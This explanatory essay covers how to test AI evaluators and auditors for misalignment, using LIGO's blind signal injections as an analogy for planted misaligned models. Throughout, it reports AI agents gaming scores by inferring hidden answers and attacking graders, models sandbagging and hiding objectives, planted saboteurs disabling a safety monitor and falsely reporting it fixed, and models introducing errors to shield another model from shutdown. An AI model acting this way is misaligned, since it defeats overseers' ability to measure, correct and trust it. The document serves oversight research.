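The follow-up trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 didn't have this separation, because the agent worked directly to raise the Petri score. The 65 percent it reached was the best of more than 50 attempts at the same measure. This exploratory result is promising, but a fair comparison with the released model's 72 percent would need fresh audits.

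In an earlier Anthropic project (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents could consult the test as often as they liked. The score ran from 0, for no improvement over the weaker model, to 1, for matching a model trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method the researchers had tuned by hand.

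Some of the agents' methods for raising their scores had little to do with better research. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the luckiest, and they worked out some of the hidden answers from small changes in the score. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents used their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks.

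The error budgets above limit how often an agent can look, but each look can also reveal too much. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a test set that returns only a yes or no for each hypothesis, without an estimated p-value. An evaluator could similarly tell the agent whether a rubric met its target without giving the exact score.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. They applied two methods from the original task, which concerned preferences between chat answers, to maths and code. One worked on both and the other only on maths. When they adapted a leading method to Anthropic's production training, the improvement was no larger than random variation, though they suspect their adaptation was part of the reason.

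### Alarms and clearances

A fault that an agent finds by exploring can justify caution at once, while a claim of safety needs confirmation. This is partly because one transcript can prove that a system is capable of concealment, but it takes more than one to show that the system rarely conceals anything. A developer can also reverse a short pause more easily than it can undo the harm from an unsafe release.

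Suppose the agent notices two concealments in tasks with urgent deadlines. The developer delays the release, and the evaluator registers a test of 200 new tasks of this kind. Eight or more concealments would confirm that the rate is above 2 percent, because a system with a rate of exactly 2 percent would reach eight only 4.9 percent of the time. If the true rate were 10 percent, the count would almost certainly reach eight. Zero concealments would show that the rate is below 2 percent. A count from one to seven would be inconclusive, so the plan should specify what happens in that case, such as a larger test or a release with a published warning.

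Critics can object that this rewards false alarms. An agent that runs thousands of experiments will always find something suspicious, and a competitor or an overzealous evaluator could use such findings to block any release. Developers might then ignore alarms, including real ones. This objection is serious because Madras and colleagues found that false patterns were common in every search that lacked a statistical filter.

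Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on what is at stake. If *p* is the chance that it is real, *H* the harm that a pause would then prevent, and *D* the cost of the delay, a pause is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *D*

If 95 percent of an agent's alarms are false, a delay is justified only when the harm it might prevent is more than 20 times the harm the delay causes. At 40 percent, the ratio only has to be above about 1.7. A two-day delay over possible help with a biological weapon would be justified even with an unreliable agent, but a month's delay over an occasional misleading summary might not be.

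The evaluator can reduce the harm from false alarms by having a person read the transcript before anyone delays a release, and by setting a deadline for the confirmatory test. It can also publish the share of each agent's alarms that later tests confirm, so developers know what value of *p* to use. That record should separate alarms by severity. Otherwise an agent could improve its record by reporting many trivial, easily confirmed faults and staying silent about a serious one it isn't sure of.

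## Planted misaligned models as a blind test of the evaluator

A record of confirmed alarms shows how often an evaluator is right when it reports a fault, but not how many faults it misses, because nobody knows about the undiscovered ones. To measure misses, someone has to hide a known fault and check whether the evaluator finds it. Physicists searching for gravitational waves ran a similar test, hiding simulated signals in their data years before they detected a real one.

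### The false signal of September 2010

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space-time that spread out from events such as the merger of two black holes. From July 2009 to October 2010, physicists looked for them with the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy. The analysts had agreed that a few chosen colleagues could secretly add false signals to the data. According to LIGO's account, there could be zero, one or more of these signals, and the answer was kept in a closed envelope until the searches were complete. Secretly inserting a known test case among real ones is called blind injection.

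*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) explains that the injection team moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. The false signal therefore went through the same instruments, software and review as a real one would.

On 16 September 2010 the physicists detected a strong signal that seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it the Big Dog. They knew it could be false but treated it as real. They alerted telescopes that could look for a matching flash of light, and checked the sensors that record ground motion, sound and magnetic disturbances. To estimate how often noise alone would produce such an event, they shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that any match had to be a coincidence. The first 100 shifts could show only that noise would do this less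 than once in 23 years. A much larger set of shifts gave a rate of once in 7,000 years.

The physicists then wrote a paper claiming evidence of a direct detection. An internal committee checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the result was ready to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope in front of about 300 people, with another 100 watching by video, and learned that the signal was false.

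The analysts had found the signal but reported two black holes, while the injection team had simulated a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the physicists traced the discrepancy to the injection team's software, which used an outdated model of the waves and had a sign error for one detector. Once they allowed for these bugs, the analysis gave the right answers. Anyone who plants a test case therefore has to check it as carefully as the evaluator's work.

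### What hiding the data cannot test

Blind analysis stops analysts from steering a result, but it doesn't show whether they would find a signal that was there. In the 500-task evaluation, a judge that never detects concealment would pass every candidate. Hiding the names, freezing the analysis and registering the limit of four would not expose this failure, because the judge misses concealment in every system.

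A plant can also expose a reasonable rule that discards real evidence. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier blind injection that the search software picked up in three detectors. A data-quality rule then discarded the Livingston detector's part of the signal because earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston. A follow-up study found that the shaking had little effect on the evidence for the signal. The physicists had planned to look for strong candidates that such rules had removed, but they learned about the injection before doing so, and nobody knows whether they would have recovered the signal.

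An evaluator's exclusion rule could fail in the same way. Suppose a candidate model conceals errors mostly when the server is slow. A preregistered rule that replaces every run containing a timeout would remove much of the evidence, even if the evaluator followed it exactly. A planted model with the same behavior would reveal the flaw.

Blind injections test people's decisions as well as their software. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) distinguishes them from routine injections, which physicists label in the data and use to check that the equipment and software work. With a blind injection, the analysts also have to decide whether the event is real, how much to investigate and what to claim. *Big Dig*, a recollection by a physicist who helped lead the review of the Big Dog, adds that that injection was the first realistic test of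 the software for estimating a signal's properties.

The possibility of a fake signal also affected how physicists treated their own expectations. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe some scientists dreaming of a Nobel Prize and others assuming the signal was fake and going to bed. Either group could have been right, so each had a reason to doubt its first reaction.

### Planted models, clean controls and the key

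The counterpart in AI evaluation is a planted model, deliberately trained to have a known hidden fault. The test also needs clean controls, which are models that went through similar training without acquiring the fault. Both go into the queue with real candidates, and the evaluator doesn't know which is which or whether the queue contains any plants.

For the 500-task evaluation, the procedure could run as follows:

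1. A keyholder who takes no part in the evaluation chooses the faults. A small team then trains copies of an earlier version of the candidate to conceal errors in 5 percent of coding tasks, and trains other copies on a similar amount of harmless material.
2. A second team measures how often each copy conceals errors, using tasks that the evaluator will never see. It rejects plants without the intended fault and controls that have acquired it by accident.
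3. The keyholder gives every model a code name and the same technical setup, then publishes a hash of the key.
4. The evaluator tests each model as if a release depended on it, and locks its verdict and full report.
5. The keyholder opens the key, and an outside reviewer counts the misses and false alarms.

The evaluator's report must be complete before step 5. If the keyholder opens the key after scoring but before the evaluator writes its conclusion, nobody learns whether the evaluator would have explained the scores away.

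An outside body is the best keyholder, because a developer that wants its evaluator to look reliable could choose easy faults. But usually only the developer can train copies of an unreleased model. The outside body could choose the faults and assign the code names, while a few of the developer's staff who have no contact with the evaluator train the models. The keyholder also needs the authority to block a release, because a planted model that passes could otherwise end up in a product.

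The record of which models were planted has to be kept after the exercise ends. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed old LIGO data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong about once in a billion years. It wasn't in the public list of injections or LIGO's internal records. They eventually found the same signal in a record of the commands sent to one detector's mirror, and concluded that somebody had made a blind injection and never documented it. The original analysts couldn't have found the signal, because only one detector was running at the time and their software needed two.

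If a planted model is undocumented, researchers might mistake its fault for natural misalignment, or a developer might train a new model on its outputs. The keyholder should therefore keep a permanent record of every planted model, including those that no evaluator found.

### From human teams to auditing agents

Most of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden fault and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to keep this objective secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability.

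Human teams can play each game only once, since they know the answer afterwards. AI agents can start again with no memory of it, so researchers can repeat the test many times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents with different tasks:

| Agent's task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the hidden objective in the game by Marks and colleagues | 13% of attempts by a single agent, 42% when another agent combined the findings of many |
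| Build a test for a named behaviour | 88% of attempts produced a test that could tell models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Search for any worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

These figures aren't comparable, because the second agent was told what to look for and the third wasn't. The third agent also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Single investigators tended to fixate on their first idea, so combining many of them helped. Anthropic had used the game by Marks and colleagues while developing the investigator, so its success rate there may overstate how well it would find an unfamiliar fault. These 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, since the agents ran on older models.

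### AuditBench's results by tool, training and behaviour

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, allows a broader comparison. Its 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of training against confession.

The researchers planted a behaviour in some models by training them on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown that behaviour. They trained other models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained every model not to confess when questioned, using one of two methods. The weaker method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

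The investigator agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one additional tool:

| Additional tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the model continues raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
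| Prefilling, which forces the opening words of a reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without a helper, the agent never tried text completion, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The agent also pursued false leads from the "honesty" tool, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

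How the fault was trained into a model mattered even more than the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3 percent of behaviours in models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession. It found only 22.2 percent in models trained on conversations with the stronger protection, and no tool raised its success rate there by more than about 2 points. Text completion with a helper found at least 82 percent of behaviours in document-trained models but 58 percent overall, which implies a success rate of only about 31 percent in conversation-trained models.

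Detection also varied greatly between behaviours:

| Behaviour and models tested | Chat only | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals; all four versions | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri summaries |
| Agrees with users who are wrong; all four versions | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri summaries |
| Criticises proposed AI regulation; documents, weaker protection | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 with prefilling or text completion and a helper |
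| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers; documents, weaker protection | Rarely | 15 of 16 with user sampling and a helper |

The AuditBench behaviour most like the one in the 500-task evaluation is "Hardcode Test Cases". When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that recognises the test cases and presents that code as a complete solution. A tool that examines the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An evaluator could score well on average on AuditBench and still be poor at finding the fault a particular developer cares about.

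Unlike in a blind injection, the investigator agent in AuditBench knows that the model has a planted behaviour. The agent also gets ten guesses. The figures measure how often it can name a fault it knows exists, but a real evaluator first has to decide whether there is any fault, which is harder. Because the benchmark has no clean models as controls, it can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

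### A blind audit with clean controls

A smaller experiment comes closer to a blind injection. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work. When a user asked one of them to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported the problem fixed. Two other versions were clean controls. Anthropic's automated auditor tested all five with its usual pre-release settings, and Bowman, who also reviews the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

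Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97 percent sure about each saboteur and gave each control a less than 50 percent chance of being one. Random coin tosses would label all five correctly one time in 32 on average. He did have some suspicions about the controls, one of which had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

The automated auditor did much worse on its own, exposing only one of the three saboteurs through its summary and average scores. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but its final summary left those cases out. The average scores didn't reveal them either, because the controls also behaved erratically. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As with LIGO's earthquake rule, the planted models revealed that the pipeline was discarding evidence it had already detected.

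### How many planted models an evaluation needs

Suppose an evaluator finds 17 of 20 planted models. Its observed detection rate is 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 62 to 97 percent, so it might miss about one misaligned model in 30 or more than one in three.

Showing that the miss rate is below 5 percent takes many more plants. If an evaluator misses exactly 5 percent, the chance that it finds all *n* planted models is 0.95^*n*. This first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 59:

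0.95^58 ≈ 0.051 and 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

So the evaluator has to find 59 out of 59. If it misses any, it needs a larger test:

| Planted models missed | Number needed to show a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The saboteur experiment was far too small to support such a claim. The automated auditor succeeded in one of three attempts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 91 percent for its detection rate. Even Bowman's three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29 percent.

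The calculation also assumes that the plants are independent examples of the faults an evaluator might face. If 59 models all hide the same fault, finding all of them shows little about whether the evaluator would find other faults. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If an evaluator found all 14, and they were a random sample of possible faults, its miss rate could still be as high as 19 percent.

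Each plant also needs a fault rate well above the limit. A model that conceals errors in exactly 2 percent of tasks will sometimes pass an honest evaluation by luck. A model that does so in 5 percent almost never will, so if it passes, the evaluator missed or excused most of the concealments. But such a plant won't reveal a judge that overlooks one concealment in ten. To measure smaller errors, the keyholder can hide individual transcripts with known concealments among the 500 and leave them out of the candidate's count. This takes much less work than training another model, but it tests only the scoring.

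A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because an evaluator that fails every model will find every plant. Suppose the evaluator also flags 2 of 20 clean controls. That is 10 percent, with an interval of 1 to 32 percent. If one real candidate in ten is faulty, 1,000 candidates would give these results on average:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty candidates | 85 | 15 |
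| 900 sound candidates | 90 | 810 |

Fewer than half of the flagged candidates would be faulty, as would about 1.8 percent of those that passed. If the detection rate were 62 percent, the lower end of the interval, about 4.5 percent of those that passed would be faulty. These figures depend on how common faults are in real candidates, which tests with planted models don't measure.

A large test may be practical. Bowman reviewed five models in two hours. At that pace, one person would need about 47 hours to review 59 planted models and 59 controls, plus computing time. LIGO's exercise was more demanding because six months passed between the signal and the opening of the envelope. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, describes the effort as extreme. An evaluator could test most planted models quickly and carry only a few through to a finished report.

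### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training like theirs changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a natural fault may be more diffuse. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained did not systematically try to hide their behaviour, and the researchers warn that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

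An evaluator that misses an obvious saboteur isn't ready to judge subtler models, but one that finds it may still miss them. A detection rate from easy plants should therefore be treated as an optimistic estimate of how often the evaluator would catch subtler models. After LIGO successfully detected a planted signal, it similarly warned that the first real signal might look nothing like the planted one.

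The keyholder can make the test more realistic by varying how the models acquire their faults. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best resembles a future frontier model, so an evaluator should report the detection rate for each method as well as the average. On AuditBench, an average would hide the gap between detection rates of 51 and 22 percent. Strong training against confession could also make some planted faults harder to find than natural ones, so the test may either underestimate or overestimate how well the evaluator finds natural faults.

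The test could also use natural faults that have already been found. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents, and the company could put the models involved back into the evaluation queue under code names. These faults would be real but few, and an evaluator trained after Anthropic described the incidents might recognise them.

A related weakness is that some planted models confess when asked, so finding their faults takes little skill. Before being trained not to confess, AuditBench's models often admitted their hidden behaviour, and those trained on documents remained more likely to confess afterwards. In the sabotage experiment, the auditor also got incriminating statements by writing the start of the models' replies and by reading their private reasoning. These methods might not work on a naturally misaligned model. Treutlein and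 colleagues think the audit would probably have succeeded anyway, because the auditor saw all three models commit sabotage.

The keyholder can question each planted model before the test and retrain or discard any that confess their fault. The keyholder can also record whether the evaluator found each fault through a confession or through behaviour, and publish the two rates separately. For the 500 tasks, only behaviour should count, because the pass criterion concerns what the candidate does.

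### When the evaluator suspects a plant

An evaluator might recognise a planted model and examine it more closely than a real candidate. The detection rate would then overstate how often the evaluator catches misalignment in real candidates. AuditBench's models are easy to recognise because they all claim to be "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". The list of planted behaviours is also public, so later evaluators may have learned it in training.

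Matched controls are the main protection. An evaluator that can spot signs of extra training will suspect the controls as well as the planted models, so it can't use those signs to tell which models are faulty. In the sabotage experiment, both controls behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the controls had behaved as well as a released model, the evaluator could have identified the sabotaging models from the scores alone.

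The real candidate may still stand out if it is the only model without extra training. The keyholder can check by asking a separate copy of the evaluator to guess which models came from the test team, then calculating a blinding index from its answers. The keyholder can also compare how many conversations the evaluator held with each model. If the evaluator averaged 300 with the plants and controls but 100 with real candidates, the detection rate measured on the plants doesn't apply to the candidates.

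Suspicion is useful if it applies to every model. LIGO's analysts knew that any signal might be false, so they examined the "Big Dog" signal thoroughly. An evaluator that expects an occasional planted model should search every model harder, as long as it can't tell when the test is over. Planted models should therefore arrive at random, and some queues should contain none.

An evaluator may also dismiss a real fault as a plant. When LIGO recorded its first gravitational wave in September 2015, one member immediately concluded that somebody had injected a fake signal without flagging it, as he recalls in LIGO's *New Territory*. After learning that the colleague he suspected hadn't done it, he assumed that the blind injection team had run a test without warning.

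The plan should require the evaluator to treat every alarm as real until the keyholder reveals which models were planted. If an alarm suggests immediate danger, the person authorized to stop the evaluation can privately ask the keyholder whether the model is a plant. The evaluator should finish its report without learning the answer, so that the plant still counts as a test.

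## What the safeguards assume about the evaluator's honesty

LIGO's analysts wanted to know whether their signal was real, so nobody had to stop them from opening the envelope early. Blinding and preregistration also work best with researchers who want the right answer. The argument for applying these practices to AI evaluators has five premises:

1. The evaluator's bias depends on information, such as the candidate's name or the count so far.
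2. Someone can withhold that information.
3. The evaluator does not try to recover it.
4. The plan records the choices that decide the verdict.
5. The evaluator can still do its work under these restrictions.

Blinding relies mainly on premises 1 to 3 and preregistration on premise 4, so one false premise doesn't defeat every safeguard.

Whether the premises hold depends on the evaluator. An error-prone evaluator misreads some transcripts but doesn't favor any verdict. A partisan evaluator favors one result, perhaps without meaning to mislead. A deceptive evaluator distorts the result on purpose. This is a real possibility, because models have introduced errors to save another model from shutdown.

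### Leniency towards every system

If a judge overlooks half of all concealments, whichever system commits them, a candidate that conceals errors in 2 percent of tasks will appear to do so in only 1 percent. It will then pass the 500-task evaluation 44 percent of the time instead of 2.8 percent. A candidate with a true rate of 3 percent will pass 13 percent of the time instead of almost never. Hiding the candidate's name won't change these results, because the judge's misses don't depend on which system it is judging.

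Premise 1 is therefore false for this error-prone judge. It is also false for a partisan judge that wants every system to pass and for a deceptive judge that would protect any AI. It holds only when the judge treats some systems differently from others.

Real judges can be this lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one, and for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 89 percent of failed runs, but only 70 percent in a set of especially hard cases. One small open model caught 46 percent of all failed runs and 1.5 percent of the hard ones.

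The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing that text changed 23 percent of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots. This is worrying for a test of concealment, where the candidate's account is in doubt. But these judges were assessing whether agents had finished their tasks, not whether they had been honest, and a few judges were too strict rather than too lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge both tended to score work lower than human raters did. A uniformly strict judge would fail safe systems rather than pass unsafe ones.

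Medical researchers face a similar problem in noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. Oczkowski (2014), in *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials*, explains that blinding stops a researcher who favours the new treatment from giving its patients better ratings. The researcher can still rate all patients alike, which makes the treatments look equally good and lets the new one succeed.

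A developer might similarly require that the candidate's concealment rate exceed its predecessor's by no more than 1 percentage point. If the true rates are 4 and 2.5 percent, the candidate should fail. But if the judge misses half of all concealments, the measured rates would be about 2 and 1.25 percent, and the candidate would pass.

Oczkowski suggests hiding from researchers whether the trial is meant to show a difference or a similarity. In the evaluation, the judge could record which tests failed and what the report said about each without being told which answers count against the candidate, though a capable judge might guess. Oczkowski also suggests designing the trial to show a difference, with a margin set in advance in case it shows only similarity. An evaluator could copy this by mixing in transcripts with known concealments and accepting the judge's scores only if the judge can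 tell those transcripts from clean ones.

Transcripts with known answers also make it possible to correct for leniency, as *Beyond Consensus* (2025) proposes for judges that accept good outputs but miss bad ones. If the judge catches half of all concealments and raises no false alarms, the limit must fall from four to one to keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent. A system with a true rate of 1 percent would then pass only 29 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent under an accurate judge.

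Blinding still helps when a judge is lenient to every model, because the judge may be even more lenient to models from its own family. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2010 review of drug trials, similarly argues that blinding still protects against biased measurement, especially of outcomes on which researchers expect the treatments to differ, such as side effects. About a third of the trials it examined were unblinded.

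### Whether the evaluator leaves hidden information alone

Premise 2 can fail by accident. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the file's purpose to the system under test. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. A partisan judge may also recognise a candidate's style without looking for clues.

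Premise 3 is clearly unsafe to assume of a deceptive evaluator, but it can also fail when an agent is only pursuing a good score. The agents in Anthropic's earlier research project worked out hidden answers from small changes in their scores, and OpenAI's agents tried to breach the system grading them. Neither case shows that the agents wanted a particular model to pass. So telling an evaluator not to look is weak protection, even if it has no stake in the verdict.

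### A weak test that follows its plan

Suppose an evaluator agent writes 500 easy coding tasks, registers them with a strict rubric and a limit of four concealed failures, and follows the plan exactly. The candidate model conceals one in ten of its failures. On realistic tasks it fails a test 40 percent of the time, so it would conceal a failure in 4 percent of tasks and almost never pass the evaluation. On the easy tasks it fails only 5 percent of the time, so it conceals a failure in 0.5 percent of tasks and passes 89 percent of evaluations.

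The plan recorded every choice except how hard to make the tasks, which was the one that mattered. An error-prone agent might make them easy through inexperience, a partisan one because easy tasks seemed fairer, and a deceptive one so that the candidate would pass. The plan, the logs and the count could be identical in all three cases.

Schumi and Wittes (2011, *Trials*) observe that trials designed to show superiority usually penalise sloppy researchers, while noninferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". A safety evaluation that clears a system when it finds few faults has the same weakness. Putting the burden of proof on the system prevents it from passing because the sample is small, but it can still pass because the tasks are easy.

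Safety researchers make many such choices, more than any plan can list. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated testing looks well defined but depends on judgements about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret and present the results.

The evaluator can check whether the test would have found a fault. Clinical trialists call this ability assay sensitivity, and they can confirm it by adding a placebo group. A trial that can't distinguish the established treatment from a placebo can't show that a new treatment is nearly as good. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* found that few of the trials it reviewed included a placebo group. A safety evaluator can make the same check by testing a model with a known fault. If a model trained to conceal one in ten of its failures also passes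 the easy tasks, those tasks are too weak to detect the concealment.

### Work that depends on judgement

Premise 5 is most plausible when success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose to automate the repair of well-understood failures partly because they could check repairs against benchmarks fixed in advance rather than rely on open-ended human judgement. Success is also easy to measure in the 500-task evaluation once somebody has settled the tasks and the rubric.

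Deciding whether a model is safe to release is harder. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes work that people can check through experiments or mathematics from "conceptual" work, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He considers humanity's record strong on the first kind and weak on the second. Combining many test results into a judgement of overall risk is at least partly conceptual. A developer can preregister that four concealments count as a pass, but can't write a similar rule for how far a pass on coding tasks is evidence that a model can safely run a company's servers.

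The restrictions on this work also affect each kind of evaluator differently. An error-prone evaluator may make more mistakes when it has less context. A partisan one can still act on its bias wherever the plan calls for judgement. A deceptive one may deliberately do less than its best, for instance by choosing not to write a test, which would then not appear in any log.

### When many copies agree

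Physicists can share a bias, for example towards agreement with earlier measurements, but they trained under different people and make different mistakes. Copies of one model share weights, so five of them may agree because they all misread a transcript in the same way.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to measure how much shared errors weaken a panel. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

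effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The table includes their results for two panels of different models, and the formula's results for several verdicts from one model on the same case. The error correlations for the single model come from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026).

| Panel | Verdicts | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
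|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, asked repeatedly | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, asked repeatedly | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Taking five votes instead of one from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. The three frontier judges came from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These figures come from judges choosing between two answers, so the correlations may differ when judges assess transcripts that involve concealment.

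Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six frontier ones. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for three frontier judges alone. Choosing a judge from another family may not help either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, found that an auditor from a different family shared just as many errors. The biggest gains came from pairing a model reluctant to commit with a decisive one.

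*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results. Models from several families solved reasoning problems without seeing the proposed solutions, and their most common answer determined which proposed solution was selected. On competition mathematics, this was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives. But a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes rarely agree, while two mistaken judges always agree when the only options are "concealment" and "no concealment".

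Disagreement among judges may be more useful than their majority vote. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, although in 99 percent of cases at least one judge in the pool was right. A person could therefore read every transcript on which the judges disagree, if there are few enough.

Evaluations that share errors also provide less evidence together than independent ones would. Suppose each of ten evaluations has a 10 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten clear it is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10 percent if the same blind spot causes every false pass. Bowkis and colleagues warn that misjudging such correlations can make an overall safety assessment badly overconfident even when no single result is wrong. They acknowledge that human researchers also share biases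 and assumptions, but expect shared weights and training to make the problem worse for AI.

### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Error-prone evaluator | Partisan evaluator | Deceptive evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the candidate's identity | Favouring one system | Little effect | Helps unless it recognises the candidate | Weak if it can look for clues |
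| Hiding the count until the analysis is frozen | Choosing exclusions to suit the result | Little effect | Strong | Weak if it can work out the count |
| Preregistration | Changing the rules afterwards | Prevents accidental changes | Strong for the choices in the plan | Removes some options |
| Separate planner and executor | Tailoring the plan or its interpretation | May catch mistakes | Strong if their biases differ | Helps if the other party is honest |
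| Registered report | Weak tests and unpublished results | Catches visible flaws | Catches visible flaws | Misses what reviewers can't see |
| Fresh tasks | Mistaking luck for a real result | Strong | Strong | Doesn't correct a weak test |
| Planted models | Missed faults, including through uniform leniency | Strong | Strong | Helps only if it can't recognise them |

Most of these safeguards work best against a partisan evaluator, since scientists developed these practices to control for their own preferences. Planted models are the main protection against an evaluator that is merely incompetent.

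### Honest bias and deliberate distortion

One view is that blind analysis and preregistration protect only against honest bias. Carlsmith compares reviewing an AI's research with reviewing an employee's code. A careful review may catch every innocent bug but miss those the employee deliberately hid. That review can still be enough if the reviewer has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything. With an AI, that evidence may be hard to get. He adds that reviewers in physics and biology have rarely had to deal with active sabotage, so their success is little evidence of how well the same methods would work against it.

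On this view, the safeguards might even do harm. A blinded, preregistered evaluation looks more trustworthy than an informal one, so people may check a deceptive evaluator's work less carefully. Bowkis and colleagues see a related danger even when the evaluator isn't deceptive. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones people are least likely to catch.

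The opposing view is that the safeguards still restrict what a dishonest evaluator can do. Without them, it could change the limit for passing, drop runs or repeat the evaluation, and people might not find out. The evaluator has fewer ways to change the verdict if outsiders hold the plan, ordinary code applies the pass criterion, and a separate machine keeps the logs. The evaluator also leaves a record of each judgement that people or a better judge can check later.

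The usefulness of that record depends on how much of it people read. Checking 50 random transcripts is enough to expose an evaluator that mistakenly misreads one in ten. But if a candidate conceals errors in ten tasks, a deceptive evaluator needs to misreport only six of them to bring the count down to four. A random sample of 50 transcripts has a 47 percent chance of including at least one of those six, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes a sample of 200, four times as many.

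Scientists often correct errors through later experiments, but Bowkis and colleagues note that developers can't safely rely on this when a mistake could lead them to release a dangerous system. For high-stakes tests, people would therefore have to reread the transcripts before release.

The second view is right as long as the evaluator doesn't operate the safeguards itself. How well they work depends on the evaluator's honesty if it holds the blinding key, keeps the logs and reports its own deviations from the plan. Other parties who control these things can prevent some distortions and expose others, but they can't make the evaluator look hard for faults. When a developer has reason to doubt an evaluator's honesty, people should also write and run some of the tests without it.
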